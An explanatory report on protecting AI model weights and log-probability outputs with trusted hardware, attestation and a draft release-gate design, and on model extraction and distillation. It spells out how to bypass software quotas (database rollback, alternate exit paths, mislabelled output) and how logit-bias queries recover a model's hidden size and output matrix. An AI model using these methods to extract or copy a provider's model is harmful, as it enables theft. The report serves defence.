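# Hardware-backed and software-only control over the release of AI model weights and outputs

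## Model weights, model outputs and two kinds of protection

Release control is the set of rules, and the mechanism enforcing them, that decides whether an AI model's weights or outputs may leave a protected system. Companies that train large models want it because someone can steal the file containing a model's weights, or collect the model's outputs and train another model to imitate them. A developer can enforce release rules with ordinary software, or with hardware that shields a computation from the administrator of the machine it runs on and can give an outsider signed evidence of what the machine has loaded. The two kinds of system may answer every request identically but still differ in who can bypass them.

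### Weights, log-probabilities and hidden states

A neural network's weights are the numbers that training adjusts until the network does its job. The largest models have between hundreds of billions and a few trillion weights, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic. The architecture is the order and layout of the arithmetic that uses those numbers. Anyone who has the weights, the architecture and enough computers can run the model without the developer's knowledge, retrain it, and try to remove any restrictions the developer trained into it.

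A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. The text so far passes through the network's layers, and each layer produces lists of numbers, the hidden states, which represent that text in a form the next layer can use. From the last hidden state the network computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary, and then turns the scores into probabilities. The log-probability of token i is

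log p_i = z_i − log Σ_j exp(z_j),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose the text is "The capital of France is", and the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.9 and "located" a probability of 0.02. Their log-probabilities are about −0.11 and −3.9. A chat user sees only the word "Paris". A customer who receives the full list also sees how every other token scored, at every step of the reply, and so learns far more about the network from the same question.

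Privileged output is output richer than ordinary answer text, such as log-probabilities and hidden states. *Beyond Attestation* (Das, 2026) proposes a way to limit how much of it leaves a system. It is one inventor's draft, submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many internet standards. Das concedes that the provider decides which output counts as ordinary. If a company sells full log-probabilities to every customer, they become ordinary output, and a mechanism that guards only privileged output will let them through.

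Weight theft and copying through outputs call for different defences. A stolen weight file is an exact copy, available as soon as the transfer ends. Copying through outputs, one form of model extraction, is gradual and usually approximate. It can rely entirely on replies that the provider chose to send, so even perfect encryption of the weight file doesn't prevent it. An employee who copies the disk gets the weights however strictly the provider caps log-probabilities.

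A developer can encrypt weights in storage and on the network, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that running the model requires full access to the weights, inputs and outputs. Homomorphic encryption, which allows arithmetic on data that stay encrypted, is not yet practical at the scale of these models. While the model runs, its weights are therefore decrypted in a machine's memory, and anyone who can read that memory can take them.

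### What the protected hardware does

Confidential computing is meant to close this gap by running programs inside a trusted execution environment, or TEE, an area that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine. *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), published by the Confidential Computing Consortium, the industry body that promotes the technology, defines a TEE as an environment that provides assurance that unauthorised parties cannot view or alter the data in use there, or alter the code. Those parties include the operating system, the system's administrators and the hypervisor, the program that divides one computer into several virtual machines. In a typical design, the processor encrypts the TEE's memory and decrypts it only on the chip. The most common form today is the confidential virtual machine, which puts a whole operating system and its programs inside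 the TEE. Nvidia's AI chips have supported confidential computing since the Hopper generation.

The case for hardware-backed protection is that each layer of a computer depends on the ones beneath it, so an attacker who controls a lower layer can undo the protections of a higher one. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give the example of a module in the operating system's kernel that isolates one process from the others, but that another kernel module can switch off. If the protection is moved into hardware, the model's owner no longer has to trust the operating system, the hypervisor or their administrators, but must still trust the chip's manufacturer.

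A remote party also needs a way to check what is running inside the TEE, which isolation alone does not provide. The hardware therefore takes a measurement, a cryptographic hash of the code and configuration loaded into the TEE. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes completely if a single byte of the input changes. Measurement is often done in a chain, where code in read-only memory measures the program that starts the operating system, and that program measures the kernel before handing over to it. Nothing measures the first link, called the root of trust, so someone has to vouch for it, usually the manufacturer. In a hardware root of trust, the chip holds a private signing key, and the manufacturer issues a certificate for the matching public key.

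Many TEEs also offer sealed storage, a way to keep secrets on an ordinary disk. The hardware derives an encryption key from a secret in the chip and, commonly, from the measurement of the code requesting it. Only the same code on the same chip can then reopen the file. Sealing hides the file's contents and exposes tampering, but an older sealed file still passes the integrity check, so someone who replaces the current file with an older copy may go unnoticed.

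### One attestation from challenge to verdict

In *Security for AI with Confidential Computing*, Bursell explains why attestation is needed, using the example of a colleague he does not trust. He asks the colleague to run a program inside a TEE, and the colleague says he has done so. This answer is worthless because Bursell wanted a TEE so that he would not have to trust the colleague. Remote attestation replaces the colleague's word with a report signed by keys in the hardware.

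The standard vocabulary comes from Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, an IETF reference document. The attester is the machine that has to account for itself. The verifier appraises its report. The relying party decides something on the strength of the verifier's answer. Suppose a model's owner rents a server from a cloud company and runs a key service that will hand over a decryption key only to an approved machine. The rented server is the attester and the key service is the relying party. With a nonce, an unpredictable number used once, the exchange runs as follows:

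1. The key service asks the verifier for a nonce and passes it to the rented server.
2. The server collects its measurements and signs them together with the nonce, using the attestation key in its hardware. The signed bundle is called evidence.
3. The server sends the evidence to the key service, which forwards it to the verifier without interpreting it.
4. The verifier checks the signature, the measurement and the nonce.
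5. The verifier returns its verdict, the attestation result. The key service applies its own policy to that result and then releases the key or refuses.

Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, spells out the checks in the fourth step. The signature must lead back to the manufacturer's certificate, or the host could simply invent a report. The measurement must match a reference value for approved software, since a genuine chip will sign a truthful report about a malicious program. The nonce must be fresh, or a recording of last month's good report would pass. The key service can also limit how long it honours a verdict. In the scheme that Birkholz and colleagues describe, it acts only while

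time of the operation − time it relayed the nonce < threshold,

with both times read from its own clock, so the two machines need not agree on the hour.

A favourable attestation verdict rests on measurements that mostly describe the state at launch, and attestation will not detect a successful exploit after that, as the Confidential Computing Consortium's *3 Degrees of Confidential Computing* (2026) acknowledges. The verdict also does not identify who operates the machine. *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) treats this as a serious omission, because a user who cannot tell whether a server is in a guarded data centre or a stranger's garage cannot judge the risk of physical attack. Das adds that trusting the environment does not settle whether a particular output may leave it.

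Verdicts also differ in strength even when the messages look the same. Birkholz and colleagues allow the attester, the component that signs the evidence, to be an ordinary process isolated by the operating system, a TEE, or specialised hardware that resists attackers who open the chip or disturb its power supply. A relying party therefore has to know what kind of attester signed the evidence to judge how far to trust a valid signature.

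### Four attackers

"Secure" is an incomplete description until it names an attacker, and four are enough for most questions about release control.

The remote customer has an account, sends requests and reads replies, so this attacker does not need to break in. The difficult case for Das is a legitimate partner, logged in and served by attested hardware, who is entitled to some privileged output and takes more. A TEE keeps outsiders from looking in, but it does not by itself stop this partner, who receives the output in ordinary replies.

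An intruder may exploit a bug in the serving software, the program that accepts requests and runs the model. A TEE's usefulness here depends on whether that program runs inside or outside it. The Confidential Computing Consortium states that TEEs do not protect against vulnerabilities in the code inside them, including the guest operating system and the application. Confidential virtual machines put a lot of code inside the TEE. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that a flaw in how the protected program parses its input could let an attacker run arbitrary code in the same environment as the decrypted weights.

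The administrator of the host controls the operating system and the hypervisor. This may be a rogue employee, a member of the cloud company's staff, or an outsider with stolen credentials. They can read ordinary memory, copy disks, replace programs and restore old backups. Software running on that host cannot reliably prevent this, because the administrator controls the software too. TEE designers mainly aim to stop this attacker, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume an adversary with complete control over everything outside the TEE. The main limit on this protection is side channels, which are clues such as timing or power use that leak from a computation. In an example from the Confidential Computing Consortium, a program takes longer to process each 1 in a secret key than each 0, so someone who measures its running time can learn the proportion of ones and narrow the search for the key.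 Academic researchers have demonstrated side-channel attacks on several real TEEs.

The last attacker has physical access to the machine, and the sources disagree about how much the hardware protects against this attacker. In 2022 the Confidential Computing Consortium counted "basic" physical attacks as in scope, including reading chilled memory chips, monitoring the wires between components and plugging in hostile devices. It excluded long or invasive attacks such as scraping chips and probing them with an electron microscope. *Narrowing the Gap* says the threat model of confidential virtual machines omits physical protection altogether. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* relays a digital-asset custodian's statement that hardware enclaves are "tamper-proof against physical access". That is a vendor's sales claim, and the consortium's documents contradict it.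 Its 2026 paper says that confidential computing does not stop all physical attacks and depends in part on the data centre's physical security.

### What a rule does and what makes it hold

Das describes a provider that lets an evaluation partner have at most 100 responses with detailed log-probabilities. The rule's behaviour is that the system releases the hundredth such response and refuses the next one. Its enforcement is whatever makes the rule hold when someone tries to break it. Das asks that any technical profile of such a system distinguish behaviour from enforcement, and warns operators against presenting a software-only gateway as hardware-backed merely because both expose the same interface.

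Two hypothetical systems apply this limit, each with a release gate, the component that makes the last check before information leaves. In the first system, the gate is an ordinary program that keeps its count in a database file. The second runs both the gate and the model inside a TEE and keeps the count in a hardware monotonic counter, which can only go up. A tester requests 101 privileged responses from each system, and each refuses the last request. In other tests, the tester sends two requests at once when only one response remains, and reuses an authorisation. If both systems are implemented correctly, their replies match every time. More tests of this kind would not distinguish the systems, because the tester sees only what a remote customer sees.

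Once the first system reaches its limit of 100 responses, the administrator can get around it in a few minutes by restoring a backup made when the count stood at 20. The gate then allows another 80 responses, for a total of 180, and the administrator can repeat this indefinitely. On the second system, restoring the backup leaves the hardware counter at 100. The administrator of the first system could also ignore the counter and read the log-probabilities directly from memory. This is an alternate exit path, a route by which the same information leaves without passing the gate. The second system's encrypted memory is meant to close it.

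| Attacker | Ordinary software, count in a database | Gate and model in one attested TEE, count in hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Remote customer | Limit holds if the code is correct | Limit holds if the code is correct |
| Intruder in the serving software | Limit fails once the intruder can change the count or avoid the gate | Limit fails if the intruder gains control inside the TEE |
| Administrator of the host | Limit fails | Limit holds, barring side channels and flaws in the TEE |
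| Someone with physical access | Limit fails | Depends on the chip, the attacker's equipment and the building's guards |

The hardware makes its clearest difference against the administrator and may make very little against the intruder. An intruder who controls the serving program inside the TEE can label a log-probability response as ordinary text and send it out, and the counter does not change even though it is working correctly. Das accepts that this is a real gap and wants the protected component that makes the final check to classify each output itself. That helps only if the intruder cannot reach the component, for instance because it runs in a separate TEE.

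The right-hand column also assumes that somebody checks the attestation and withholds something valuable if the check fails. Otherwise the administrator could run the second system's software on an unprotected machine, where it might give customers the same replies as before. The Confidential Computing Consortium makes the same point about servers that only switch on the hardware features. These servers gain some isolation, but they do not meet its definition of confidential computing because nothing keeps sensitive data from a downgraded machine. A log of refused requests is therefore decent evidence that the limit works against customers, but an operator who says that its own administrators cannot exceed the limit has to show which gate is running, what would happen if it were not, and that there is no other path out of the system.

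## A software release gate and what its author says it cannot prove

Das supplements the proposal for a release gate with a program that anyone can run. Revision 03 of the draft, dated 6 September 2026, describes this software reference implementation, written in Python. It shows how the design behaves but does not include the hardware that would enforce it. A reader can use it to follow one release from request to delivery. Das is unusually frank about the attackers it cannot stop.

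The design starts from the rule that "computation is not authority to release". A model may compute full log-probabilities inside a protected system, but that does not entitle anyone outside to them. The output remains a candidate release, which no outsider can use, until the gate approves it.

A candidate output needs a release authority before it can leave. This is a small authenticated record that permits that output to go to a particular recipient. Das wants each authority to work only for its own output and destination, unlike the many online credentials that work for anyone who holds them. Each authority also carries a security epoch, a number that the operator raises after a change such as a new policy or a suspected break-in. Raising the number is meant to cancel all outstanding authorities.

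### Release 100 through the code

The evaluation partner in the running example is allowed 100 responses with detailed log-probabilities and has already received 99. The partner sends another request, and the model computes the answer. Das divides the steps that follow among several small Python modules.

The program begins by putting the log-probabilities, called the payload, into a record with the facts on which the decision depends. These include the model, the requester, the class of output, the destination, the quantity, the policy, the epoch, a nonce and the budget that the release will draw on. It writes these facts in a fixed order, so that the same content always produces the same bytes, and computes a digest with the hash function SHA-256:

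d = SHA-256(payload, attributes)

Changing one probability or the recipient's name would produce a different d, so the digest commits the program to this release. The draft's main text also gives pseudocode for the decision, in which the digest covers only the attributes. Code that followed it literally would let someone swap the payload after approval, unless one of the attributes was a hash of the payload. The Python version hashes both the attributes and the payload, and one of its tests alters the payload to check that the gate detects the change.

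The policy module then looks for a rule that allows this combination of model, requester, destination, output class, policy and epoch. If there is no such rule, the program refuses the release, and it has no branch that permits one by default.

Next comes the budget. The program keeps its count in SQLite, a small database that comes with Python and can store everything in one file. It opens an immediate write transaction, which locks out other writers before the program reads the count. With u units already used, a request for q more and a limit of L, the release may go ahead only if

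u + q ≤ L.

Here 99 + 1 ≤ 100, so the program raises the count to 100 and records a reservation with its own identifier.

It can now issue the authority. For this it uses an HMAC, a keyed hash that only a holder of the secret key K can compute or check:

tag = HMAC-SHA-256(K, [d, reservation, model, class, destination, epoch, budget, quantity])

The authority consists of the fields and the tag. Anyone can copy it, but if someone changes a field, the tag no longer matches, and creating a new tag requires the key.

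The candidate and its authority then reach the release gate, which repeats the important checks instead of relying on the earlier modules. It verifies the tag and the digest, compares the model, class, destination, epoch, budget and quantity, and confirms that the reservation is still open. It also rereads the current epoch from the database. Das added this check after a code review found that an authority issued in epoch 7 could remain valid in epoch 8, so a revocation would not have cancelled permissions already issued. A weaker form of the problem remains for long streamed replies. A system that checks the epoch only when the stream opens may keep sending after the authority is cancelled, and the draft sets no maximum delay.

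If everything matches, the gate marks the authority as consumed and then returns the payload. If the program crashes between the two steps, the partner loses one of the 100 responses and receives nothing. With the steps reversed, a crash could leave a delivered response unrecorded, and the partner could get another in its place. Das accepts the occasional lost response so that none is ever sent twice. This guarantee covers only the handover inside the program. A service that sends its replies over a network would need acknowledgements, timeouts and recovery rules that the code does not contain.

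### Release 101, a replay and two requests at once

When the partner asks for a 101st response, the model may still compute it. The reservation then fails because 100 + 1 exceeds the limit of 100, so the program issues no authority and the gate does not release the log-probabilities.

Suppose someone keeps a copy of the authority for release 100 and presents it again. Its tag is still correct, since the authority has not changed, but the gate rejects it because the database lists it as consumed. Attaching the old authority to a new output also fails because the digest no longer matches.

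If two requests arrive together when the count is 99, a program without a lock could read 99 for both, approve both and write 100 twice, having released 101 responses. The reference code uses a lock to make one request wait until the other has finished. It then reads 100 for the waiting request and releases nothing.

The limit counts releases, and Das lets each operator decide what one release is, which could be a complete response, a chunk of a stream, or a batch. This choice greatly affects how much information can be released under the limit. If each response counts as one release, a ten-token reply and a 4,000-token reply each use one unit, although the longer reply contains 400 times as many lists of log-probabilities. For tighter control, an operator could use the quantity field to count units by length.

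### Eight properties and fourteen tests

Das lists eight properties that a full system should have. R1 to R7 concern enforcement, and R8 concerns what a remote party can learn about that enforcement. The right-hand column compares the Python program with each property.

| Property | Requirement | In the Python program |
|---|---|---|
| R1, computation and release kept apart | Computing an output does not authorise its release | Present |
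| R2, specific binding | An authority works only for the stated model, output class, destination, epoch and budget | Present |
| R3, rollback resistance | Restoring old software or a machine snapshot cannot bring back spent allowance | Absent; the count survives only an ordinary restart |
| R4, atomic reservation | Simultaneous requests cannot both spend the last unit | Present, within one database |
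| R5, replay resistance | A used authority cannot release anything new | Present, while nobody restores the database |
| R6, alternate-path closure | The same information cannot leave by a path that avoids the decision | Absent |
| R7, failing closed | If a check fails, nothing leaves through the gate | Present |
| R8, attestable state | A distant party can obtain evidence that the mechanism is active | Field names only, with no attestation |

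The program comes with 14 tests, and Das reports that a freshly unpacked copy passed all of them. One confirms that an authorised release goes through. Ten attempt releases that the rules forbid. Three of these test the budget, with a request after it has run out, a request for more than remains, and a race for the last unit. Another three attempt a release to a different destination, under a stale epoch, or under an epoch that changes midway. The other four use a spent authority, an altered payload, altered attributes or a forged tag. The last three of the 14 tests confirm that the count survives a restart, that a reservation returns to the budget only when nothing can have left, and that the program does not advertise hardware protection it lacks.

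For R1, R2, R4, R5 and R7, the tests provide reasonable evidence that the gate holds against a customer who can only send requests. They provide little evidence that it holds against the host's administrator. The restart test comes closest, but restarting a process is about the mildest thing an administrator can do. No test covers R6, and a test of the gate hardly could, because R6 concerns paths that never call the gate.

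### What the program reports about itself

For R8, Das sketches a set of fields that an attested system might report about its release control. The Python program fills in four of them as follows:

- Grade of protection: `SOFTWARE_REFERENCE`
- Rollback protection: false
- Alternate exit control: false
- Type of gate: software API exit

The gate has no rollback protection because an administrator can restore an older copy of the database file, as in the earlier example where the count drops from 100 to 20. The program's SQLite settings make its records more likely to survive a crash, but they don't help against someone who restores an older disk image. Restoring a snapshot taken between a reservation and its consumption would also revive an authority that the replay test shows to be spent, and an older snapshot could reopen an epoch that the operator had closed. Replay resistance and revocation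 therefore both depend on rollback resistance, which needs some protected state outside the restorable file.

Alternate exit control is false because the gate governs only the code that calls it. Reading the log-probabilities from memory, as in the earlier example, bypasses it. An AI chip can also pass data to another device by direct memory access, which the main processor's software does not handle byte by byte. Das also lists debuggers, diagnostic tools, telemetry, shared memory, storage and network services as possible exits, and the Python program controls none of them.

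The fourth field gives the gate's location. "Software API exit" means the gate is at the point where a Python function returns the payload to its caller. A gate in the chip's firmware would be much closer to the wires that carry data out.

Two further limits explain why the grade of protection, recorded as `SOFTWARE_REFERENCE`, is so low. First, the demonstration uses a fixed HMAC key, published with the code so that others can reproduce the results. Anyone can therefore compute a valid tag for a copy that still uses that key, so a valid tag does not prove that the policy module approved anything. Das concedes that a production system has the same weakness if its key leaks, and recommends keys tied to protected hardware. Second, the program performs no attestation. It produces the fields itself, with no hardware to sign them and no verifier to compare them with a manufacturer's reference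 values.

The draft also contains an invented example of a hardware-protected system. It uses the same field names, but reports `HARDWARE_PROTECTED`, sets both protections to true and places the gate at the accelerator's exit. Someone running the Python program could edit the four values and produce the same text. The program's report that it lacks these protections is therefore easier to believe than another system's claim to have them, because an operator has little reason to invent a weakness. Das says that a bare statement that alternate exits are under control is not enough. A verifier would have to trace it to evidence about the components that guard those exits, such as the firmware, the memory-transfer settings and the debugger configuration.

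### A privileged output with an ordinary label

Every check described so far assumes that the output has been classified correctly, so log-probabilities with a false label can still leave by the ordinary serving path. Das keeps that path so that strict control does not burden every chat reply. The cryptography does not prevent the leak, because a hash ties a false label to its payload as firmly as a true one, and an output on the ordinary path never reaches the gate that would check the hash. One of the 14 tests changes attributes after the program has issued an authority, and the gate detects the change, but none of the tests starts with a wrong label.

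The draft's remedy is to classify the output at the exit. A sibling draft, *Attestation-Bound Execution Finality for AI Accelerators and Confidential Workloads* (Das, 2026), uses a similar precaution for payments. The gateway rebuilds the description of a transfer from the request it received instead of accepting a digest from the program requesting the transfer. If that program has permission to send 100 dollars and asks for 100,000, the mismatch is plain.

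Model outputs are harder to classify than payments. A component could probably recognise a raw table of log-probabilities by its shape. It would have more difficulty with the same numbers spelled out within a reply, and more still if a compromised program encoded them in its choice of words. Das does not claim to eliminate covert channels of this kind. Classification at the gate would therefore stop crude mislabelling but might miss more careful attempts.

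### From a software gateway to silicon

Das proposes that operators strengthen the gate in four stages:

1. In a software gateway, existing serving programs classify privileged output and apply the quotas, destination limits and replay checks.
2. In a TEE, the budget and the release decisions move into an attested environment, so that they depend less on the host.
3. In the accelerator or its protected firmware, the checks move close to the point where data leave the AI chip, which gives drivers and the host fewer chances to go around them.
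4. In silicon, future chips could provide dedicated circuits for counters that only go up, single-use permissions and checks on outgoing data.

The Python program models the first stage. A customer may not notice the later stages, because the operator can replace everything behind a function that returns log-probabilities without changing the function's name. The stages differ in how many components someone has to trust, which is generally fewer when the gate is closer to the physical exit.

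Some fields can remain false after a move to a later stage. If an operator moved the program into a TEE but left its SQLite file on the host's disk, the administrator could still supply an older copy, for the same reason that sealed storage alone does not prevent rollback. Das admits that an insider with root access (full control of the operating system) or physical access to the accelerator can typically bypass software or firmware enforcement. At every stage, the design assumes that anyone trying to extract the information does not control the gate.

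The reference code uses one database, but a large provider runs a model on thousands of chips in several regions. Making all of them update one counter would slow the service, so Das suggests dividing the allowance in advance. Four machines could each receive 25 of the partner's 100 responses, so that no two could use the same one. But if all the partner's requests went to one machine, it would refuse the 26th unless the machines could safely transfer allowance between them. Das leaves the protocol for such transfers to later work. He also warns against letting several customers share an allowance, because one of them could use it up on purpose to lock out the rest.

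### The standing of the draft and its code

The draft's heading names the IETF working group on remote attestation, but neither that group nor the IETF has adopted or endorsed the draft, and it will expire on 10 March 2027 unless a new version replaces it. The text is changing quickly. Das published revision 02 on 31 August, six days before this one, without the code appendix or the long section of sceptical questions. Revision 02 also lacked the passage on how a software gateway differs from hardware enforcement, so the warning against presenting one as the other is a late addition.

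The author has a financial interest in the idea. Das (2026), in *Sangam Das' Statement about IPR related to draft-das-rats-frontier-model-extraction*, disclosed a related patent application of about 8,598 pages. No patent office had yet granted its claims. Das offers licences on reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, possibly for a fee, but only for claims needed to implement a specification the IETF has adopted. No such specification exists yet, so a company that built the gate today could not rely on that offer. Publishing the code does not grant a patent licence either. The code first appeared with a companion draft about OpenAI and Anthropic, neither of which has a stated connection with the project. Das (2026), in *Sangam Das' Statement about IPR related to draft-das-rats-openai-anthropic-extraction*, listed six patent applications for that draft.

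In the disclosure for the main draft, Das reports paying the filing costs from personal savings and valuing recognition more than money. Even so, an inventor with pending claims benefits if readers conclude that ordinary quotas are inadequate. The admissions about memory access, stolen keys and mislabelling go against that interest, and readers can check most of them by reasoning about the design. These admissions therefore deserve more confidence than the expectation that chipmakers could build the later stages without slowing their products.

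Das wrote the program with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which also helped construct the tests and review the code for attacks. If the model got a requirement wrong, the same mistake could appear in both the program and the test meant to catch it. No independent professional has audited the code, and nobody has formally verified it.

The draft provides no hardware evidence. Its tests ran on a virtual machine with five virtual processors and no GPU, and did not use a TEE, a hardware counter or accelerator firmware. The benchmark times only Python, SQLite and other local software, and the draft describes the overhead on a production system as "genuinely unmeasured". It suggests that a fast version could attest the machine at the start and then make each release decision locally, which is plausible. But nobody has published the delay per release, or the number of releases per second, for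 any system that provides the hardware protections.

### What quotas and authorisation already do

RAND's *Model Extraction*, an entry in its guide to AI security, already lists access controls and query limits as safeguards against copying a model through its replies. Any provider that sells log-probabilities can check a customer's account and stop supplying them at 100. It is therefore fair to ask what the draft adds to existing limits on customers.

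Attestation normally takes place when a session or workload starts, before its later outputs are known. Other proposals record outputs after they are produced. *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026) defines a signed record that links a model's identity to hashes of one request and its reply. These receipts carry sequence numbers, so an auditor can notice a gap, but by then the reply has been sent, and a missing receipt would not have stopped it. Das wants a decision on each privileged output before it leaves the system, with any refusal enforced at the point of exit.

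An ordinary quota also acts before release, however, so timing alone cannot be the whole difference. Das therefore gives four tests for telling the proposed design from an ordinary policy check. The Python program does not pass them all:

- The design fails if the same information can leave through another interface or device. In the Python program it can.
- The design fails if the counter only records releases. The Python counter controls them, so the program passes.
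- The design fails if an earlier component checks the permission and the exit does not. The Python gate checks again before it returns the payload, so the program passes for any output that reaches the gate.
- The design fails if someone can reuse a permission through replay, through rollback, or for a different output. The program stops simple replays and substitutions, but a restored database defeats it.

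By its author's own criteria, the reference code does not achieve what the draft calls execution finality, the property that no privileged output has an external effect until the gate has verified a current permission for it. The code is a careful quota that ties each permission to one output and counts without race conditions. Many simpler quotas may not do this, but they protect against roughly the same attackers. Enforcement that holds against the administrator would set the design apart, but so far it exists only as a specification.

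Even a complete system would cover only privileged output. Das acknowledges that most known cases of distillation have used ordinary text replies, which the gate lets through. The most likely user is therefore a provider that gives selected partners richer access than the public gets and worries that they will take more than agreed. Such a provider could benefit without waiting for its competitors to adopt the gate.

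The individual techniques are familiar. Databases have long used transactions to prevent double spending, and keyed hashes and single-use permissions are standard tools. Das contributes a single list of requirements for privileged model output, along with fields for declaring which requirements a system meets. It is unsettled whether this calls for a new standard. In the sibling draft, Das writes that a relying party can already use attestation results when it authorises an operation, and asks whether existing token formats and attestation messages could carry the new permissions without another protocol.

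## Copying a model through its outputs

Das wants to ration log-probabilities because a customer who collects enough of them can calculate part of the network that produced them. Researchers did this to commercial models in 2024, in some cases for a few dollars. In the large copying campaigns of 2026, operators instead collected millions of replies and trained their own models to imitate them. A release gate can block the calculation if it counts the right quantity, but it can only slow this kind of training, whatever hardware the gate runs on.

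### Why logits reveal a model's hidden size

The scores z that a model gives to the tokens in its vocabulary are its logits. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, exploited the fact that the last step from hidden state to logits is a plain matrix multiplication:

z = W g

Here g is the last hidden state, a list of h numbers. W is the output matrix, with h columns and one row for each token in the vocabulary. The hidden size h tends to grow with the model, and developers often keep it secret. It is much smaller than the vocabulary. In Meta's LLaMA models, for example, h ranges from 4,096 to 8,192 and the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens.

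If h were 2, every logit vector would be a weighted sum of the same two columns of W, whatever the prompt. Once a customer had two logit vectors that weren't multiples of each other, they could build any later one from those two, perhaps as twice the first plus three times the second. The customer would then know that h is 2 without seeing W or g.

With n prompts, the customer can put the logit vectors side by side in a matrix Q:

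Q = [z₁ … zₙ] = W [g₁ … gₙ], so rank(Q) ≤ min(n, h)

The rank of Q is the largest number of its columns that are linearly independent, meaning that none can be built by combining the others. It normally rises by one with each new vector until it reaches h. Rounding errors make the stopping point hard to see, so Carlini and colleagues computed singular values, which measure how strongly Q extends in each independent direction, and looked for the sharpest drop. For Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a hidden size of 2,048, they could not find the size with fewer than 2,048 vectors, but slightly more were enough. Their estimates were off by at most one for five of six open models. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, they got 757 instead of the 768 in its design, and found that the model effectively uses only 757 of its dimensions.

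The same calculation recovers W itself, up to a change of coordinates. For any invertible h × h matrix A,

W g = (W A)(A⁻¹ g),

so W and W A can produce identical logits, and the customer cannot tell which one the provider stores. Selling log-probabilities instead of logits gives no protection. They differ from the logits by one constant per vector, which disappears when the customer subtracts one token's value from all the others.

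### One hundred vectors against 4,096 dimensions

If the evaluation partner is allowed 100 privileged responses from a model with a hidden size of 4,096, and each response contains one full logit vector, Q has 100 columns and a rank of at most 100. A model with a hidden size of 8,192 would give the same result, so the partner learns only that h is at least 100. To see the rank stop rising, the partner needs at least 4,097 vectors, which would take 41 budgets of 100, either from accomplices or from resetting the same budget.

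If the operator counts whole replies, two replies of 4,000 tokens each would be enough for this attack. The limit of 100 units prevents the attack only if each unit is one vector, or at most a few dozen vectors.

The companies that Carlini and colleagues studied did not sell full vectors. OpenAI returned log-probabilities for the five likeliest tokens, but it also let customers add a bias B to the logits of tokens they chose. A customer could lift four tokens into the top five alongside a reference token R, read off their log-probabilities y, and compute

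zᵢ − z_R = yᵢ − y_R − B.

Each query therefore gave four logits, so one full vector takes 25,000 queries with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. Finding the hidden size takes only slightly more than 4,096 logits from each of 4,097 vectors. That is about 1,025 queries per vector, or 4.2 million in total, though Carlini and colleagues had ways to reduce this number. A partner limited to 100 single-token queries would get 400 logits, less than a tenth of what the calculation needs from one vector.

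Without such a limit, millions of short queries were cheap. With OpenAI's permission, the researchers tried the attack on five of its models:

| OpenAI model | Hidden size found | Cost of finding it (US dollars) | Cost of the output matrix (US dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | 1 | 4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | 2 | 12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | 2 | 12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | 200 | 2,000 (estimate) |
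| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | 800 | 8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five sizes were right and asked the researchers not to publish the last two. The researchers extracted the full matrix only from ada and babbage. The output matrix is a small part of a model. In the smallest LLaMA, it has 32,000 × 4,096 entries, or about 131 million, which is roughly 2% of the model's 7 billion weights. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to get past this layer, because the layers below it are not simple multiplications. Their experiment proves that real weights can leak through an API, but not that a customer can calculate a whole language model this way.

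OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in response, to block the attack or make it more expensive. Hiding the log-probabilities would not have been enough, because a customer who can still set biases can adjust them until the model picks a different token, and so work out the logits from ordinary text. The most precise attack of this kind needed 3.7 queries per logit, compared with 0.25 when log-probabilities were available. A gate that guards only privileged output would let those replies through, so the provider also has to restrict what customers may ask for. Carlini and colleagues suggested replacing biases with a list of forbidden tokens, which would stop the attack, or refusing requests that combine biases with log-probabilities, which would make it about ten times as expensive. They also considered rate limits, but noted that a customer could get around them by opening many accounts,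 and that the provider would then have to pool its records of everyone's queries.

Finlayson and colleagues found the same weakness at about the same time, so secrecy would probably not have protected the providers for long. A provider can calculate that 100 vectors are too few to reveal a hidden size of 4,096, but later research has not produced a comparable threshold for copying in general. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) judge in *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* that current theory cannot quantify how much an attacker can extract under different constraints. Providers therefore cannot calculate how many ordinary replies are safe to sell.

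### The distillation campaigns of 2026

Distillation means prompting one model for outputs that can serve as training data for another, as the policy researcher Helen Toner explained to the US Senate when describing the disputed, unauthorised kind (Toner, 2026). Developers routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones, but they object when a competitor does it, which their terms of service forbid. According to the Frontier Model Forum's industry brief *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), the student model's abilities depend partly on how many outputs its developer can obtain, so limiting the volume of outputs has some value.

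Early in 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all reported campaigns to copy their models through their outputs. The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026) describes a memo in which OpenAI told US lawmakers that the Chinese company DeepSeek was using "obfuscated methods" to get around its defences. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) gave the most detailed account. It attributed more than 16 million exchanges, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese companies: MiniMax (over 13 million), Moonshot AI (3.4 million) and DeepSeek (150,000).

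By September the numbers were much larger. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) named seven Chinese companies and gave these counts for five of them:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
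| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

The same month, three US agencies warned about six Chinese firms (eSecurity Planet, *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, 2026). Their warning listed GPT, Gemini and Grok as targets alongside Claude.

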